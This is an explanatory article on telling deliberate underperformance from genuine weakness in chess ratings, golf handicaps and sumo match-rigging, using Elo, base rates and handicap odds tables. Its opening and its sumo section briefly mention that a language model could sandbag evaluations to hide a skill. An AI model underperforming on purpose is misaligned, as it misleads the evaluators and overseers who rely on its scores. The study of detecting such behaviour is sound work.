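# Telling deliberate underperformance from genuine weakness in game play

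## What separates a deliberate loss from a weak one

Sandbagging is performing below one's ability on purpose, to lower a rating or evaluation score or to raise a handicap. Golfers do it to get extra strokes, and chess players do it to enter prize sections for weaker opponents. Researchers who test AI systems worry that a language model could do it to hide a skill. Sandbagging is hard to detect with statistics because a player who loses on purpose can get the same score as a weak one.

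A chess player rated 1800 plays ten games against opponents rated 1600, winning three and losing seven. A player with that rating advantage would on average score about 7.6 points out of ten, so this is a bad result, and it has three possible explanations.

A player's poor performance may have one of three explanations. *Genuine weakness* is poor performance by a player who is trying and cannot currently do better. This includes a player with a fever, or one whose rating dates from ten years ago, even if she used to play better. *Low effort* is poor performance by a player who could do better but is not trying, though she is not aiming to lose either, like someone who rushes her moves because she has a train to catch. *Sandbagging* is underperforming on purpose to lower one's rating.

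A *thrown game* is a single game or bout that a player loses on purpose, for any reason. A player who loses for a bribe throws the game but isn't sandbagging, because she isn't trying to keep her rating down. A sandbagger can keep her rating down without throwing any games, for example by agreeing to draws in positions she could win.

Sports bodies draw these lines in different places. US Chess' *Code of Ethics* (2025) lists deliberately losing a game as unethical, whether for payment, to lower one's rating or for any other reason. The international chess federation's *FPL Regulations 2024* (2024) list sandbagging as a form of cheating, along with match-fixing and result manipulation. The IOC's *Olympic Movement Code on the Prevention of the Manipulation of Competitions* requires an intentional act or omission aimed at improperly altering a result or the course of a competition. The international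 luge federation's *Competition Manipulation* page is broader, covering not doing one's best as well as losing on purpose. That wording includes the player with the train to catch, while the US Chess clause on deliberate losses does not.

### Ability and aim

A player who loses deliberately has the skill to do better but uses it to reach a different outcome. The evidence therefore has to address both whether she could have done better and whether she wanted to. If it shows only that she could have, she may simply not have tried hard. Showing that she stood to gain from losing doesn't rule out weakness either, because many people who would profit from a loss lose honestly.

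In theory, a player's moves alone may not show whether a loss was deliberate. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe an agent as a pair: a reward function, which is what the agent wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. They show that an observer who sees only the actions cannot recover the pair, because for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. If one pair fits the behaviour, so does the pair with both signs flipped. In chess, a player who wants to win and reliably picks bad moves plays the same game as one who wants to lose and picks moves that serve that goal. Preferring the simpler explanation does not settle the question, because they show that the flipped pair is about as simple as the original, measured by the length of the shortest program that outputs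 it. Watching the agent in more situations does not necessarily help either.

The theorem is probably less alarming than it sounds, because it puts no limits on what the planner can be, whereas anyone investigating a chess player does. An investigator assumes that skill does not suddenly disappear the week before a prize event, or that a player who finds a five-move combination on Monday will not miss a free queen on Tuesday. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people judge each other's aims all the time, and conclude that they must share assumptions of this sort, which observation alone cannot supply. So every test for sandbagging relies on such an assumption, and is best challenged by disputing it.

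Losing badly enough also takes skill. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better one can predict an agent's choices by supposing that it pursues a given goal, at whatever level of competence fits best, than by supposing that it chooses at random. Their example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. A mouse that picks at random scores 0. One that goes to the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always gets it scores 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 as well, because such a perfect record of failure is very unlikely to be an accident. (They mention that one could put a minus sign on this case, and leave it off for simplicity.)

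The idea helps catch sandbaggers only in extreme cases. A player who loses every game to opponents who move at random has shown that she can tell good moves from bad. But the 1800-rated player wins three games in ten against 1600-rated opponents, as an honest player rated about 1450 would, so her score alone can't distinguish her from that player.

### What a rating takes for granted

The figure of 7.6 points out of ten comes from the Elo system, the standard way to rate chess players, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. It turns the gap between two ratings into an *expected score*, the average result that the system predicts for a player against a given opponent, with a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0:

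expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

For an 1800 player against a 1600 player, the exponent in the Elo formula is −200/400, or −0.5. Ten to the power −0.5 is about 0.316, so the 1800 player's expected score is 1/1.316, or about 0.76. The 1600 player's expected score is about 0.24.

After an event, the system changes the rating by K × (actual score − expected score), where K sets how fast ratings react. In *The US Chess Rating system* (Glickman and Doan, 2025), K is 800 divided by the sum of the number of games in the event and an "effective" number of earlier games, which reflects how reliable the old rating is. For an 1800 player with a few dozen earlier games, K over a ten-game event is about 25, so scoring 3 when the formula predicts 7.6 lowers her rating by around 110 points.

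When a player scores below her rating, the rating system counts the whole shortfall as lost strength, because its formula has one number per player and no term for effort or intent. *Opponent Indifference in Rating Systems* (Bodwin and Zhang, 2022) describes the usual model, in which each player has a hidden true rating that determines her chances of winning and a visible rating that the system keeps adjusting towards the hidden one. This works only if players try to win. If a player loses on purpose, her visible rating moves towards a level she chooses.

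Designers of rating systems do worry about deliberate losing, mostly about whether their systems reward it. Bodwin and Zhang consider it obviously desirable that a player who wants a high rating should always do best by trying to win, and they describe how a popular system, Glicko-2, failed to ensure this. Glicko-2 keeps a volatility figure for each player, and the more erratic her results, the more each game moves her rating. Pokémon Go players found that they could lose many games until they faced only much weaker opponents, alternate wins and losses to raise their volatility, and then win a few games to end well above their starting rating. Ebtekar and Liu (2021), in *An Elo-like System for Massive Multiplayer Competitions*, prove that their system offers no such reward for playing badly.

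But a proof like that covers players who want a high rating, whereas a sandbagger temporarily wants a low one and can get it by losing in any system that deducts points for losses. Organisers can limit how far her rating falls. US Chess sets a floor by taking a player's highest established rating, subtracting 200 and rounding down to the next hundred, so someone who once reached 1941 cannot drop below 1700. Floors of this kind run from 1200 to 2100. Winning $4,000 in a section for players under 1800 raises the floor to 1800, so the winner can no longer enter that section.

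### What to compare the result with

One bad result fits all three explanations, so a tester has to compare it with an estimate of what the player can do, usually called *reference strength*. That estimate can come from roughly three places, and Chess.com's help page *What is a Sandbagger?* gives a sign for each.

One kind of evidence is the player's performance elsewhere. The help page suggests looking more closely at anyone who plays a tournament far above their stated rating. Such a gap is decent evidence of the player's ability but weak evidence that they deliberately lowered their rating, because children improve quickly, adults come back after years away, and a run of bad luck can leave an honest rating too low.

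Intent is easier to detect when the incentives change. If a player does badly when losing benefits them and recovers when it doesn't, weakness is an unlikely explanation, because it should not depend on the prize. Chess.com treats a string of losses right before a tournament or club match as a sign of deliberate losing. Economists have made the same comparison with sumo wrestlers who face an opponent in need of a win. The comparison doesn't rule out low effort, which also responds to incentives. Someone saving her energy for Saturday's tournament may well lose on Friday without meaning to.

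The pattern of errors can also help reveal a deliberate loss. A weak player would probably make more mistakes as positions get harder, but still capture an undefended queen. Someone pretending to be weak has to choose where to make mistakes, and may choose the wrong places. Chess.com describes sandbaggers who resign several games in a row after a few moves, some of them giving away the queen first so that the loss looks like the result of a blunder or a misclick. Models that compare each move with a strong engine's choice can measure move quality in subtler cases. However, real misclicks happen, and a strong player who knows what weak play looks like can imitate it.

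### How much a flag is worth

Whichever comparison testers pick, they usually express the outcome as a *z-score*, which is how many standard deviations the observed result is above or below the expected one. Ignoring draws, the standard deviation of the 1800 player's score over ten games is 1.35 points, so her score of 3 against an expected 7.6 gives a z-score of −3.4. On a bell curve, a result that low occurs about once in 3,000 tries.

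That figure relies on the bell curve, which is inaccurate for only ten games. An exact count gives about 1 in 365. The more serious problem is that both figures hold only if she was playing at 1800 strength that day. Bodwin and Zhang cite an expert estimate that a chess player's strength varies by about 200 points either way from day to day, though they found no statistical validation for it. At 1600 strength, she would score three or fewer about one time in six. A large z-score is therefore a reason to doubt that she was trying her best at her usual strength, but it doesn't show whether she was holding back or having a bad day.

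A tester wants to know how much more often the evidence appears when a player is sandbagging than when she is not, which is called the *likelihood ratio*. For example, if a test flags 90% of sandbaggers and 1% of other players, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 90.

Whether a flag is enough evidence of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, depends on the *base rate*, the share of players who are sandbagging. Suppose the base rate is 1 in 1,000, and a test catches 90% of sandbaggers but also flags 1% of other players. Among 100,000 players, it flags 90 of the 100 sandbaggers and 999 of the 99,900 others, so about 8% of the 1,089 flagged players are sandbaggers. In terms of odds, a flag raises 1 to 999 to 90 to 999, because sandbaggers are 90 times as likely to be flagged as other players. If the base rate were 1 in 50, about 65% of flagged players would be sandbaggers.

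A second positive result from an equally good test would raise the probability of deliberate underperformance from 8% to 89%, but only if the two tests' errors are independent. Often they aren't, because the same cause can affect both tests. For example, a player who lost on Friday because of a fever may still be ill on Saturday.

Chess has rough numbers of this kind for a different offence, secretly getting help from a computer. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo who builds statistical tests for such cheating, puts its prior likelihood at between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 10,000 for games in person, and between 1 in 50 and 1 in 200 online. In *Fraught Issues in Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*, Regan (2023) considers a z-score of 3.54, which a fair player reaches about once in 5,000 tries. On the generous assumption that every cheater reaches it, a player with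 that score in person has between a one-third and a one-half chance of having cheated. For the same score online, the chance is above 95%.

### Patterns chosen after looking

These calculations assume that the tester knew what to look for before seeing the games. Regan counts about 100,000 entries a year by players in notable events, so about twenty fair players will reach a score of 3.54 each year by luck alone. The 1 in 5,000 odds of such a score are therefore very weak evidence if the tester calculates them only after noticing the player's results.

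The same thing happens inside a single event. Regan describes a player who seems to have cheated only in games 5 to 8 of a nine-game tournament. Nine games contain 45 unbroken stretches, and far more combinations if patterns with gaps, such as games 4 to 6 plus 8 and 9, would also have counted. An accuser who picks the worst-looking stretch has in effect tested them all and reported one. The Bonferroni correction is a crude fix that multiplies the probability by the number of patterns that would have qualified, and it may leave nothing significant. It is better to name the pattern first and then test it on games nobody has looked at.

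In a famous example, the former world champion Bobby Fischer claimed for years that Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov had prearranged every game of their 1985 title match. His one concrete piece of evidence was that in the fourth game, from move 21, White made 18 moves in a row to light squares. In *Chess, Chance and Conspiracy*, the biostatistician Mark Segal (2007) found that if each of White's 63 moves were a coin toss between light and dark, a run that long would have a probability of 0.00009. Correcting for the 144 games the two men played in their title matches raises this to 0.013, and counting runs on dark squares, which would presumably have struck Fischer just as much, would raise it further. The coin-toss assumption is also wrong, because 33 of White's 43 legal moves went to light squares when the run began. Using the actual share of legal moves to light squares at each turn raises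 the probability to 0.0065, before any correction for the number of games.

Segal also checked the moves with the chess program Fritz and found those in the run no worse than the rest. They were slightly better, though not significantly, and he concedes that the comparison may be too small to detect much. He then searched a database for long grandmaster endgames with bishops on opposite colours, which favour such runs. Five of the eleven he found had a run of at least 18, and one had a run of 46, though these games were also longer. Fischer himself had played 13 straight moves to dark squares against Samuel Reshevsky in 1957. The same calculation gives that run a probability of 0.0023, which makes it more suspicious than the 1985 run. But Segal had searched Fischer's games for such an example, so it is no stronger as evidence than Fischer's was. A run of moves to light squares is therefore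 no reason to think the 1985 match was dishonest, though none of this proves that it was honest.

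## Golf: how rare is a round far better than the handicap

Unlike Fischer, golf officials have a table of odds worked out before the suspicious result came in. It lists how often a golfer with a given handicap should beat it by three, seven or ten strokes. Handicap committees use the table to look for players whose handicaps are too high.

A handicap is the number of strokes a golfer may take off her score so that she can compete with better players. The calculation starts by converting each round into a *score differential*, which allows for the difficulty of the course:

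score differential = (score − course rating) × 113 / slope rating

The course rating is roughly the score an expert would make on the course. The slope rating reflects how much harder the course is for an ordinary golfer than for an expert, with a standard value of 113. *5.2b For 20 Scores*, part of the United States Golf Association's handicap rules, sets a player's *Handicap Index* at the average of the lowest 8 of her last 20 differentials.

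The other twelve rounds don't count, so the index describes how she plays on a good day. In *Beating your handicap by nine strokes* (2009), Dean Knuth, a former senior director of the USGA's handicap department, gives the example of a golfer with a handicap of 15 on a course rated close to 70. This golfer should average 88, three strokes worse than his handicap, and play to his handicap in one round out of six.

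In a net event, the lowest score after subtracting the handicap wins, so a golfer who plays like a 10 but has a handicap of 16 starts six strokes ahead. To keep her handicap that high, she has to keep good scores out of her best eight. Golf Digest's *Inside the mind of a sandbagger* describes players who tank rounds at convenient times and track which old scores are about to drop out of the record. In Golf Monthly's *We Tell Him He’s A Cheat*, a golfer says his friend submitted a card for a round at their club when the friend was at work. The rules now slow a handicap index's rise once it is more than 3 strokes above its recent low and limit it further at 5, much as rating floors do in chess.

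Bad rounds are poor evidence that a golfer is underperforming on purpose. *Outlier identification procedure for reduction of handicaps*, a 1994 paper by Knuth, Scheid and Engel of the USGA's research team, reports that bad scores stray farther from a golfer's average than good ones do, especially among weaker players. A 105 from someone who usually shoots 92 therefore needs no special explanation, but a 74 does. Golf officials mostly wait until the player has a reason to win, and then examine the good round.

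### Seven strokes better

The *net score differential* is the differential for a round minus the player's index, so it is negative when the player beats their handicap. The USGA's *Appendix E Score Frequency and Probability Table*, from its 2016 handicap manual, gives the example of a golfer with an index of 10.5 who shoots 74 on a course with a rating of 70.2 and a slope of 126. Her differential is (74 − 70.2) × 113 / 126, or 3.4, so her net score differential is 3.4 − 10.5, or −7.1. A golfer with her handicap should do that well or better about once in 535 rounds.

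The USGA's current *Score Frequency/Probability Table* gives the same round a higher probability, about 1 in 391. A few of its rows show how quickly the odds lengthen as the score improves, and how much they depend on the handicap. Each entry is the average number of rounds a player needs to do at least that well.

| Net score differential | Index 0.0–4.9 | 10.0–14.9 | 15.0–19.9 | 20.0–24.9 | 30.0–34.9 |
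|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| −3 | 38.5 | 24.7 | 21.1 | 18.0 | 13.7 |
| −5 | 210.9 | 93.3 | 68.6 | 51.2 | 31.0 |
| −7 | 1,282.2 | 391.4 | 251.2 | 161.8 | 74.5 |
| −8 | 3,361.9 | 743.0 | 451.2 | 265.7 | 109.3 |
| −10 | 15,812.0 | 2,204.6 | 1,431.9 | 715.9 | 226.6 |

The USGA's *Appendix E Exceptional Tournament Score Probability Table*, in an edition from before 2016, gives a probability of 1 in 1,200 for the golfer who shot 74. The gap between this table and the current one is much wider for extreme rounds. For a mid-handicap player who beats the index by ten strokes, the older table gives 1 in 37,000 and the current one about 1 in 1,400.

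The change in how the index is calculated probably explains little of the difference between the older and newer odds. According to Maine Golf's *Basis of Handicap Index Calculation*, the formula before 2020 averaged the best 10 of 20 differentials and multiplied by 0.96. For someone with an index in the mid-teens, that gives nearly the same number as the current average of the best 8. The older figures for very rare rounds were more likely wrong. Knuth and colleagues acknowledge that the tails of a golfer's scores are hard to define precisely, whereas the 2016 edition drew on 7.3 million posted scores. Knuth (2012), in *Handicap Guru*, still gave odds of 37,000 to 1 for beating the handicap by ten strokes and estimated 100,000 to 1 for fourteen.

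Even 7.3 million scores don't give a committee the odds it wants, those for an honest golfer, because they include rounds by sandbaggers and by people who were improving fast. They also combine steady golfers with erratic ones. Knuth and colleagues estimate that a golfer whose scores have a standard deviation of 5 may be getting two strokes too many, while one with a standard deviation of 2 may need two more. An honest but erratic golfer will beat her handicap by seven strokes more often than the table suggests.

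### Correcting the handicap automatically

In 1991 the USGA introduced a procedure that lowers a handicap without anyone having to accuse the player. Knuth and colleagues set out the steps:

1. Collect the player's tournament scores from the last 20 rounds and the current calendar year.
2. Go on only if at least two of those differentials beat the index by 3.0 strokes or more.
3. Average the two best.
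4. Add an allowance, which is 3.0 for a player with two tournament scores, 3.5 for three, 4.0 for four, and so on up to 6.5 for forty or more.
5. If the result is at least 1.0 below the index, make it the new index, unless the club's handicap committee overrides it.

In one example, a golfer with an index of 17.6 has three tournament scores, and the best two are 82 and 83 on a course with a rating of 70.6 and a slope of 130. The two differentials are 9.9 and 10.8, averaging 10.35. Adding 3.5 gives 13.85, so his index drops to 13.9.

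Step 4 gives a larger allowance to golfers who play more tournaments, to correct for picking out only their two best results. By luck alone, the best two results from forty tournaments will be better than the results of someone who plays only two.

Knuth and colleagues put the procedure's error rate at about 1 in 200 for high handicappers, 1 in 300 for average players and 1 in 400 for low handicappers. The procedure had reduced the handicaps of about 16,000 of 3.4 million golfers, or 0.47%. If all 3.4 million were honest and had enough tournament scores to qualify, errors at those rates would produce between 8,500 and 17,000 reductions, at least half the actual number. Many golfers play few tournaments, so the real number of errors must be lower, but the paper doesn't report how many golfers were eligible. It does report that 92% of 7,200 clubs approved of the procedure and thought it identified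 the right golfers, but this is weak support because the clubs had no independent way to check.

Scheid also pointed out that a 1-in-200 threshold makes little sense without long-term records, because a player could otherwise turn in a "once-in-a-lifetime" score every twenty rounds. He thought loosening it to 1 in 50 would penalise many honest players.

The World Handicap System, which replaced the American system in 2020, can reduce a player's index after a single exceptional round. Under the rule in MGA's *Exceptional Score Reduction*, a help page from an American regional golf association, a differential 7.0 to 9.9 strokes below the index takes 1.0 off each of the player's last 20 differentials, and one 10.0 or more below takes off 2.0. Casual rounds count as well as tournaments. An honest golfer with an index of 32 will trigger the reduction about once in 75 rounds, but it lowers her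 index by only one stroke, and the effect fades as new scores replace the old ones. The USGA's *Local Guidance for Rule 7* asks committees to review anyone with several reductions or a single 2.0 reduction, and warns that a single 2.0 reduction may just mean that the player posted the wrong score.

### The World Amateur

Officials can lower a player's handicap without judging the player's motives, but disqualifying someone for sandbagging is a judgment of motive, or at least the player will take it as one. The World Amateur Handicap Championship in Myrtle Beach, South Carolina, both lowers handicaps and disqualifies players. Knuth reports in *BUSTED!* that nearly 3,100 golfers entered in 2010 and that officials disqualified 30 of them for cheating.

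One of the 30, whom Knuth calls J.D., entered with an index of 24.4. He shot 90 in the first round, at odds of 40-to-1, and 88 in the second, at 130-to-1. Officials cut his handicap, and he then shot 79, at 1,650-to-1. They disqualified him because the combined odds were over a million to one. (The product is about 8.6 million.)

Gorant (2010) watched the committee at work for *Sandbagger's Hell at the World Am*. By the first night, a golfer had beaten his index of 19.4 by ten strokes, which the odds table then in use put at 37,000-to-1. The committee lowered his index to 17.4 and let him keep playing, and the next day he beat the new index by two strokes. Gorant gives the odds of that as 121-to-1, though the older USGA table gives 1 in 21 for that margin.

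When a golfer's first or second round looked suspicious, the committee checked the golfer's past scores and tournament history and phoned the club professional who had signed the handicap form. Some of the professionals said they had been expecting the call. The committee's head, Tyler Hahn, estimated that about 3% of players had their handicaps adjusted in a typical week. He tried to wait until Thursday to disqualify anyone, because he expected players who were merely having a few good rounds to return to normal by then.

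### What 3,100 golfers will do by luck

Knuth gives the odds of beating a handicap by eight strokes as 1 in 1,138. Among 3,100 honest golfers, an average of 2.7 would do so in each round, and the chance that nobody would is only about 7%. These odds apply to an index between 13 and 22, so a real field would differ somewhat. On the current table, the rate for an index of 15 to 20 is 1 in 451, or nearly seven golfers per round. Even the ten-stroke margin that alarmed the committee in 2010 would occur about twice per round at the current odds.

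A single exceptional round in a large field is almost no evidence of cheating. The lowest net score in the Myrtle Beach World Amateur's records belongs to a golfer with a handicap index of 31.1 who shot 76, beating the index by more than 17 strokes. The event's *Disqualified* recounts that staff first assumed a typing error and rang the professional to ask whether the player had quit after 12 holes. The score was genuine, and seven below the player's age. The organisers seem to have accepted the explanation that it was the round of a lifetime.

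An honest golfer has a 1 in 1,138 chance of beating her handicap by eight in a given round. If rounds are independent, her chance of doing so in two particular rounds is about 1 in 1.3 million. Four rounds contain six pairs, so in a field of 3,100, someone should do it twice by luck at about one four-round tournament in seventy. A golfer whose true index is 8 but who plays off 16 can beat her handicap by eight just by playing to her real ability, which she does about once in five rounds. On the current table, one such round is about 85 times as likely from her as from a true 16, and two are about 7,000 times as likely.

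Knuth made roughly this argument to a *Golf Digest* reader, C.T. Brown of Lakewood, New Jersey. In 2009 Knuth had answered a question about a golfer who beat his handicap by nine strokes in a tournament. He put the odds at 3,577-to-1 and said the man's handicap committee should investigate. Brown objected to this kind of answer because it treated a golfer having a rare good day as guilty of something shady. Brown had a handicap of 22 and had beaten it by good margins in two of three rounds at his club championship. He wrote that he normally scored between 90 and 95 but shot in the low 80s two or three times a year.

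In his reply, printed in *What's a Sandbagger?*, Knuth said that every golfer can have one great tournament round, but that two show the player's potential is better than the handicap. This is a better rule than his 2009 advice to investigate after one. Brown's letter also somewhat supports it. On a course rated about 71, a 22-handicapper who shoots 83 has beaten his handicap by about ten strokes, and the odds of that are 1 in 716 in the current table. He would need to play about 1,400 rounds a year to do it twice. Either Brown was unusually erratic or his handicap was too high. Neither would show that he cheated, and Knuth didn't accuse him of cheating.

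### When multiplying the odds goes wrong

The event's most extreme case is a golfer with an index of 16.0 whose four differentials were 7.7, 10.6, 8.2 and 6.3. The organisers multiplied the odds of the four rounds and got 200 billion to one. The differentials average 8.2, and since golfers average about three strokes over their handicap, these scores are ordinary for someone with an index of 5. The odds are a very good reason to reject the index of 16.0, but they are not evidence of how it came to be wrong.

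A handicap may be too high without any dishonesty. On the golf forum The Sand Trap, one golfer told another poster, DoctorK, that the odds assume a stable handicap. He had beaten his own in 10 of his last 15 rounds after changing his swing. A golfer who beats his handicap one time in five has about a 1 in 9,000 chance of doing that, but this golfer had improved. Myrtle Beach World Amateur's *Designed for Fair Play* adds that slumps and injuries can leave a player with a temporarily high index just before an event. Golf Monthly's *I See So Much Manipulation. It’s Very Discouraging* notes that golfers who don't bother to enter their scores during a good run also end up with handicaps that are too high, sometimes unintentionally.

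Good form can also last a week. Suppose a golfer with an index of 16 plays three strokes better than usual in one week out of ten. In that week, she is as likely to beat her handicap by eight as she normally is to beat it by five, about 1 in 69. Across all weeks, her chance of beating it by eight in both of two given rounds in the same week is about 1 in 46,000. Multiplying the usual odds of 1 in 451 for each round gives 1 in 204,000, which understates her chance by a factor of more than four.

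And multiplying exaggerates the odds even when the rounds are independent. Another of the disqualified golfers, "Slim", had rounds at 121-to-1, 21-to-1 and 21-to-1, which multiply to about 1 in 53,000. That is the chance of three rounds at least that good in that order. A committee that goes by the product would have been just as suspicious of a 1-in-2,700 round followed by two at 1 in 4.5, or of many other combinations. The chance that three independent rounds give a product of *x* or less is

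*x* × (1 + L + L²/2), where L = ln(1/*x*)

For Slim this comes to about 1 in 750, so around four honest golfers in a field of 3,100 would look as suspicious as he did. For J.D. it is about 1 in 59,000, and the expected number in the same field is 0.05. Both figures are slightly too generous to the players because the table uses whole strokes. J.D.'s handicap was almost certainly wrong. Slim's scores alone don't justify disqualifying him, though the committee may have known more about him than Knuth reports.

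Evidence about intent usually came from sources other than the odds. One golfer beat his index by at least two strokes on three consecutive days and told the committee that he had played only five rounds that year. After he was disqualified, a friend wrote in to defend him and mentioned that they played together four or five times a month. Another golfer posted scores in the high 90s and 100s just before the event, though he had regularly broken 80 two years earlier. He had entered the World Amateur with an index of 14.2, but a fellow competitor recognised him from money games he had been playing all summer under a different name, with an index of 6.9.

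Committees can also compare casual rounds with competitive ones, as Golf Monthly's *Can (And Should) Handicap Secretaries Do More To Spot Bogus Handicap Submissions?* recommends. A golfer who holds back only when there is nothing to win will score better in competition, but so will one who concentrates harder when there is a prize.

It is uncertain how many golfers sandbag. *Sandbagging* (Sachau, Simmering and colleagues, 2014) reports that most of the 2,400 golfers surveyed said they would not, even if they could get away with it. The Myrtle Beach World Amateur now mostly avoids having to judge whether a player is sandbagging. Its 2026 rules, *Handicap Information*, prevent anyone in a net division from playing off an index higher than their lowest of the past 12 months, and a computer applies reductions for exceptional scores to all of a player's rounds, including earlier ones. The committee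 can still make a player ineligible for prizes if it finds that the handicap doesn't reflect the player's potential, whatever the reason.

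## Sumo: losing when the opponent needs the win

In professional sumo, anyone who knows the ranking rules can list in advance the bouts that a wrestler has a reason to lose. A golf committee, by contrast, rarely knows which rounds a sandbagger played badly on purpose, so it waits for a round that is too good. *Winning Isn't Everything* (Duggan and Levitt, 2002) used the ranking rules to look for thrown bouts among more than 32,000 that Japan's top wrestlers fought between January 1989 and January 2000. A wrestler who throws such a bout is selling or trading a win to an opponent who needs it more, not trying to lower his own rank.

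Each of the 66 or so top wrestlers fights 15 bouts in a tournament, one a day. He moves up the rankings if he wins at least eight and down if he doesn't. An ordinary win is worth about three places, but the eighth is worth about 11. If a wrestler with seven wins and seven losses faces an 8–6 opponent on the last day, he therefore has far more to gain from winning than his opponent has to lose, since the opponent will move up either way.

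Duggan and Levitt roughly estimate that one place in the rankings is worth $3,000 a year, which makes an eighth win worth about $33,000 and an ordinary win about $9,000. If the two wrestlers are evenly matched, each would win an honest bout half the time. Fixing the result is then worth about $16,500 to the 7–7 wrestler and costs his opponent about $4,500, so any payment between those amounts leaves both better off.

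### Too many eighth wins

If every bout were a coin toss, 19.6% of wrestlers would finish a tournament with seven wins and 19.6% with eight. The actual figures were 12.2% and 26.0%. Nine wins were also more common than six, at 16.2% against 13.9%, where coin tosses would give 15.3% for each. Duggan and Levitt had expected the extra nine-win finishes, because a wrestler who buys a win on day 13 or 14 may turn out not to have needed it.

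Treating bouts as coin tosses assumes that all wrestlers are equally strong, so Duggan and Levitt also ran a regression that accounts for who was fighting. It predicts the result of each bout from whether one of the two men is "on the bubble", meaning that he has fewer than eight wins but can still reach eight. On day 15 this applies only to wrestlers with seven wins, on day 14 to those with six or seven, and so on. If both men are on the bubble, or neither is, the bout counts as ordinary.

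The regression also has *fixed effects*, which are separate constants for each wrestler and each opponent, so that a strong wrestler's usual wins aren't mistaken for an effect of the bubble. The strictest version has a constant for every pair of wrestlers, so it compares a bubble bout only with other bouts between the same two men, using their record against each other as the reference strength.

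All versions give similar results. On day 15, wrestlers on the bubble win about 25 percentage points more often than expected. The excess is about 15 points on day 14, 11 on day 13 and 5 on day 12, with no clear excess on day 11. In the strictest version, the day-15 figure is 12 standard errors from zero, which rules out luck but not an honest explanation.

### Trying harder

A wrestler who needs one more win has a strong reason to try harder, so he might win more often without any deal. His opponent, already safe with eight wins, might also ease off to avoid an injury, which would be low effort rather than a thrown bout. Duggan and Levitt mostly argue against the first explanation, that the wrestler who needs the win tries harder. They briefly consider altruism, but doubt that many wrestlers would give up about $10,000 to help a rival.

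The best evidence against all of this comes from the two wrestlers' next meeting, which happens within a year in 74% of cases. A wrestler who won on the bubble wins that meeting about 10 percentage points less often than he had been beating the same opponent just before the bubble bout. The effect is gone by the meeting after that, and wrestlers who lost on the bubble show no such dip. If the winner had merely tried harder, or his opponent had eased off, their next result should return to normal, whereas a wrestler returning a favour will do worse than normal.

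The Japanese economists Hori and Iwamoto repeated the test on the same years in *Match-Rigging in Professional Sumo*, leaving out the four highest ranks, whose members usually aim for more than eight wins. Among the rest, a wrestler who had won on the bubble did 14.5 points worse than expected against the same opponent in the next tournament. A wrestler who had lost on the bubble did only 1 point worse, well within the margin of error.

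Duggan and Levitt calculate that wrestlers return about two-thirds of the excess wins in this way. They consider two-thirds of a future win too little in return for throwing a bout now, so they suspect that wrestlers were also paid in cash, though they had no data on payments.

Accusations by insiders provide another good test. Two former wrestlers publicly named 29 men as corrupt and 14 as refusing to rig bouts. *Hawaii sumotori deny bout-rigging allegations* (Parker, 2000) reports that one of the two, Keisuke Itai, admitted to losing many of his bouts on purpose. The 18 active wrestlers he named all denied the accusation. The Honolulu Star-Bulletin (2000) reported that the sumo association's chairman also presented a 1996 magazine article in which Itai had reportedly denied that wrestlers lost on purpose for money.

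However reliable Itai was, the results fit the two men's lists. When both wrestlers were on the corrupt list, the one on the bubble for his eighth win won 26 percentage points more often than in their ordinary bouts. When either man was on the clean list, the difference was between −3 and +4 points and never statistically significant. If extra effort explained the gap, it should have appeared for clean wrestlers too, since they need the eighth win just as much. The accusers published their lists after most of these bouts, and their memory of who had won when it mattered may have influenced whom they named. That could exaggerate the difference between the groups, but it probably can't account for a gap of more than 20 points.

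Duggan and Levitt also looked for deals between *stables*, the training houses where wrestlers live. Wrestlers from the same stable never fight each other. For every 10 points better that bubble wrestlers did in the other bouts between two stables, the bubble wrestler in a given bout was about 3 points more likely to win. Duggan and Levitt argue that effort would not produce this pattern, because a stable whose wrestlers do better when they need a win should also resist well when the opponent needs one. This is fairly strong evidence of deals, but weaker evidence that the stables arranged them. The measure leaves out only the bout being predicted, so it can include earlier bubble bouts between the same two wrestlers, who may have had a private arrangement. It also combines the results of both stables' bubble wrestlers, so a stable that did very well on the bubble could raise it without returning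 any favours.

The evidence from newspaper coverage is weaker. Match-fixing allegations were in the news around three tournaments in the data: May 1996, November 1999 and January 2000. Over the last three days of an ordinary tournament, being on the bubble raised a wrestler's chance of winning by 12 to 16 percentage points. In these three tournaments the effect was 15 to 19 points smaller, so the advantage disappeared. Extra effort wouldn't explain the drop, because a wrestler still needs his eighth win when reporters are watching. But an opponent who usually eases off might try harder under scrutiny. The evidence also covers only three tournaments, and in the strictest version of the regression the drop just misses significance at the 5% level.

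The bubble advantage also disappears when the opponent is in the running for a prize, such as the $100,000 for winning the tournament. Duggan and Levitt infer that such an opponent won't sell the bout. That is plausible, but the advantage should disappear in an honest sport too, because both men have a lot at stake and will try hard, so this test does little to distinguish rigging from differences in effort.

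Career stage doesn't help much in telling thrown matches from genuine losses either. A wrestler with five years at the top is about 4 percentage points more likely to win on the bubble than a newcomer. Duggan and Levitt suggest that it takes time to earn a reputation for keeping a deal, but veterans may also be better at handling pressure. A wrestler about to retire has little time left to return favours, so he should find them harder to get. Retiring wrestlers do slightly worse on the bubble, by 2 to 4 percentage points, but the standard error is at least as large as the effect.

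Wrestlers who expect to meet often should also find it easier to cooperate. Duggan and Levitt reported in an earlier working paper that bubble wrestlers won more often against opponents they had met many times. In the published version, the effect was small, in the opposite direction, and well within the margin of error.

Hori and Iwamoto's data on trainees, who wrestle in the lower divisions, give another reason to doubt that extra effort explains the excess wins. Trainees fight seven bouts in a tournament, and their fourth win brings a similar jump in rank. Those who needed to win their last bout did so no more often than expected, with a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Trainees earn little, so they have less reason to try hard, but unlike the wrestlers who show the excess, they also have no money to buy wins and rarely meet the same opponent in the next tournament.

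The statistical sign of deliberate losing in sumo is therefore that losses depend on the incentive. Researchers have looked for the same pattern in language models told that a high score has consequences. Wrestlers may also try harder when they need a win, but the results of the next meeting and the insiders' lists make deliberate losing a much more likely explanation.

### Half of the bubble bouts

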